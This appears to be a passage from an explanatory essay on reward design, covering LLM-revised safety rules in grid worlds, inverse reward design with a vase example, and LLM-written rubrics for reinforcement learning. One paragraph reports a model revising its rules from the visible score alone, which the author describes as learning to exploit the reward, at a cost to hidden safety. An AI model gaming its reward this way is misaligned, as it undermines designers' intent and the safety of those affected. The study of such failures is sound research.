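With warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually took the longer route by the final round. It wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. The median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five grid worlds, although results in one varied widely across three repetitions.

Gallego presents the rule about the box as correct reasoning about the hazard, but the rule gives only the direction of the push, not the reason for the danger. If the corner were on the other side of the board, following the same rule could push the box into it. The designer can at least read and correct the rule, which is much harder with a trained neural network.

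For comparison, Gallego had the model revise its rules using only the visible score. In a racing world where Claude's first plan was already safe, the median hidden score ended at −10, compared with 20 for the safe plan. The visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model seems to have learned the wrong lesson, although Gallego describes the result as the model learning to exploit the reward. The prompt may have contributed, since it included "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even the dangerous ones.

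The method tolerated false alarms fairly well. When half of the safe steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the most sensitive world. Gallego didn't test what happens when dangerous steps trigger no warning. That is probably the greater risk, since the model then has no warning to learn from.

These rules guided a model that chose each move itself. A designer could also add them to the prompt of a model that writes rewards, but the monitor would still need a way to detect damage. To learn not to break vases, the robot has to break one in training and the monitor has to detect it, so whoever built the monitor supplies the missing requirement.

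### Treating the reward as evidence

A robot can also allow for omissions that nobody has found yet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and asks which true rewards would have led the designer to write it:

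P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

Here w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, w for possible true weights, and M for the training environment. P(w) is the prior probability that w is the true set of weights. P(w̃ | w, M) is high if the behaviour that w̃ produces in M would score well under w.

Consider the robot that learned to carry boxes in a room without a vase. Whatever weight the designer truly puts on vases, the same written reward works equally well in that room. The missing vase term is therefore no evidence that vases don't matter, and the robot's uncertainty about them stays as it was. Suppose that it later faces a choice between a path through a vase, which takes 3.9 seconds, and a path around it, which takes 4. It considers two possible true rewards:

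| Path | Score if vases don't matter | Score if breaking one costs 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | −3.9 | −13.9 | −13.9 |
| Around the vase | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The robot breaks the vase if it follows the written reward literally, but goes around it if it chooses the plan with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this cautious approach in simulated landscapes where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward, and their robot largely avoided the lava.

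This caution would also make the robot avoid harmless or useful things that the designer never considered, and if it is uncertain about enough of them, it may do nothing useful. The robot also needs some way to represent the vase, because it can't be uncertain about vases in particular if its sensors can't distinguish a vase from empty floor.

When a language model writes the reward, part of the inference still works, because the training room contained no vases and behaviour there gave no information about them, whoever wrote the code. But the assumption about the author no longer holds. Eureka selects a reward because it raises the success score, so the selected reward is evidence about that score and only indirectly about what the designer wants. In DrEureka's running task, a robot making this inference could conclude that the designer wanted only speed, because the reward that produced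 the dragging gait would have scored highest on speed.

A language model can also include terms that don't affect behaviour in training, such as a penalty for vases when the training room has none. The robot would learn nothing from such a term using the original formula, although the term may reflect what people commonly want. To use it, the robot would instead need to estimate how likely the model is to write each reward, given the description and the designer's true wishes.

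Inverse reward design assumes that the reward produces behaviour the designer would accept. This assumption becomes more reasonable again if the designer watches the trained robot and accepts its behaviour, though only for the situations the designer saw. The approach therefore suits rewards revised through human comments better than rewards chosen by an automatic search.

### Rubrics written from a prompt

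Language models also write the standards used to train other language models. A rubric is a checklist for scoring answers, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives its usual form as a reward:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, cₖ one criterion, s the score for that criterion and wₖ its weight. As with a robot's reward, the prompt often leaves the model to choose both the criteria and the weights.

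*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics written from the prompt alone with rubrics written from the prompt and a reference answer. On medical questions, models trained with the prompt-only rubrics performed worse. This fits the pattern in robot rewards. A model given only a question about headache tablets, for example, can infer that the answer should be accurate and clear. A doctor's answer might also ask about blood thinners before suggesting aspirin, which the model can then add to the rubric as a criterion.

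Some later systems rewrite their rubrics during training. In an example the same survey takes from a system called EvoLM, a criterion changed from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a requirement that the answer be 144, with the reason for it. The second version is much easier to check, but it is useful only if 144 is right. A model that writes such a criterion without a reference answer has to solve the problem first, and if it gets the answer wrong, the rubric will reward the model being trained for making the same mistake.

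Specific criteria don't remove all disagreement about broad qualities. For goals such as helpfulness, the survey reports a rank correlation with human consensus of only 0.3 to 0.4, even when the rubric describes each level of performance. If there are no ties, the rubric and people order 65% to 70% of answer pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

A reference answer can supply only what its author included. If a doctor wrote the answer with a healthy adult in mind and didn't mention pregnancy, a rubric based on that answer may leave out pregnancy too.
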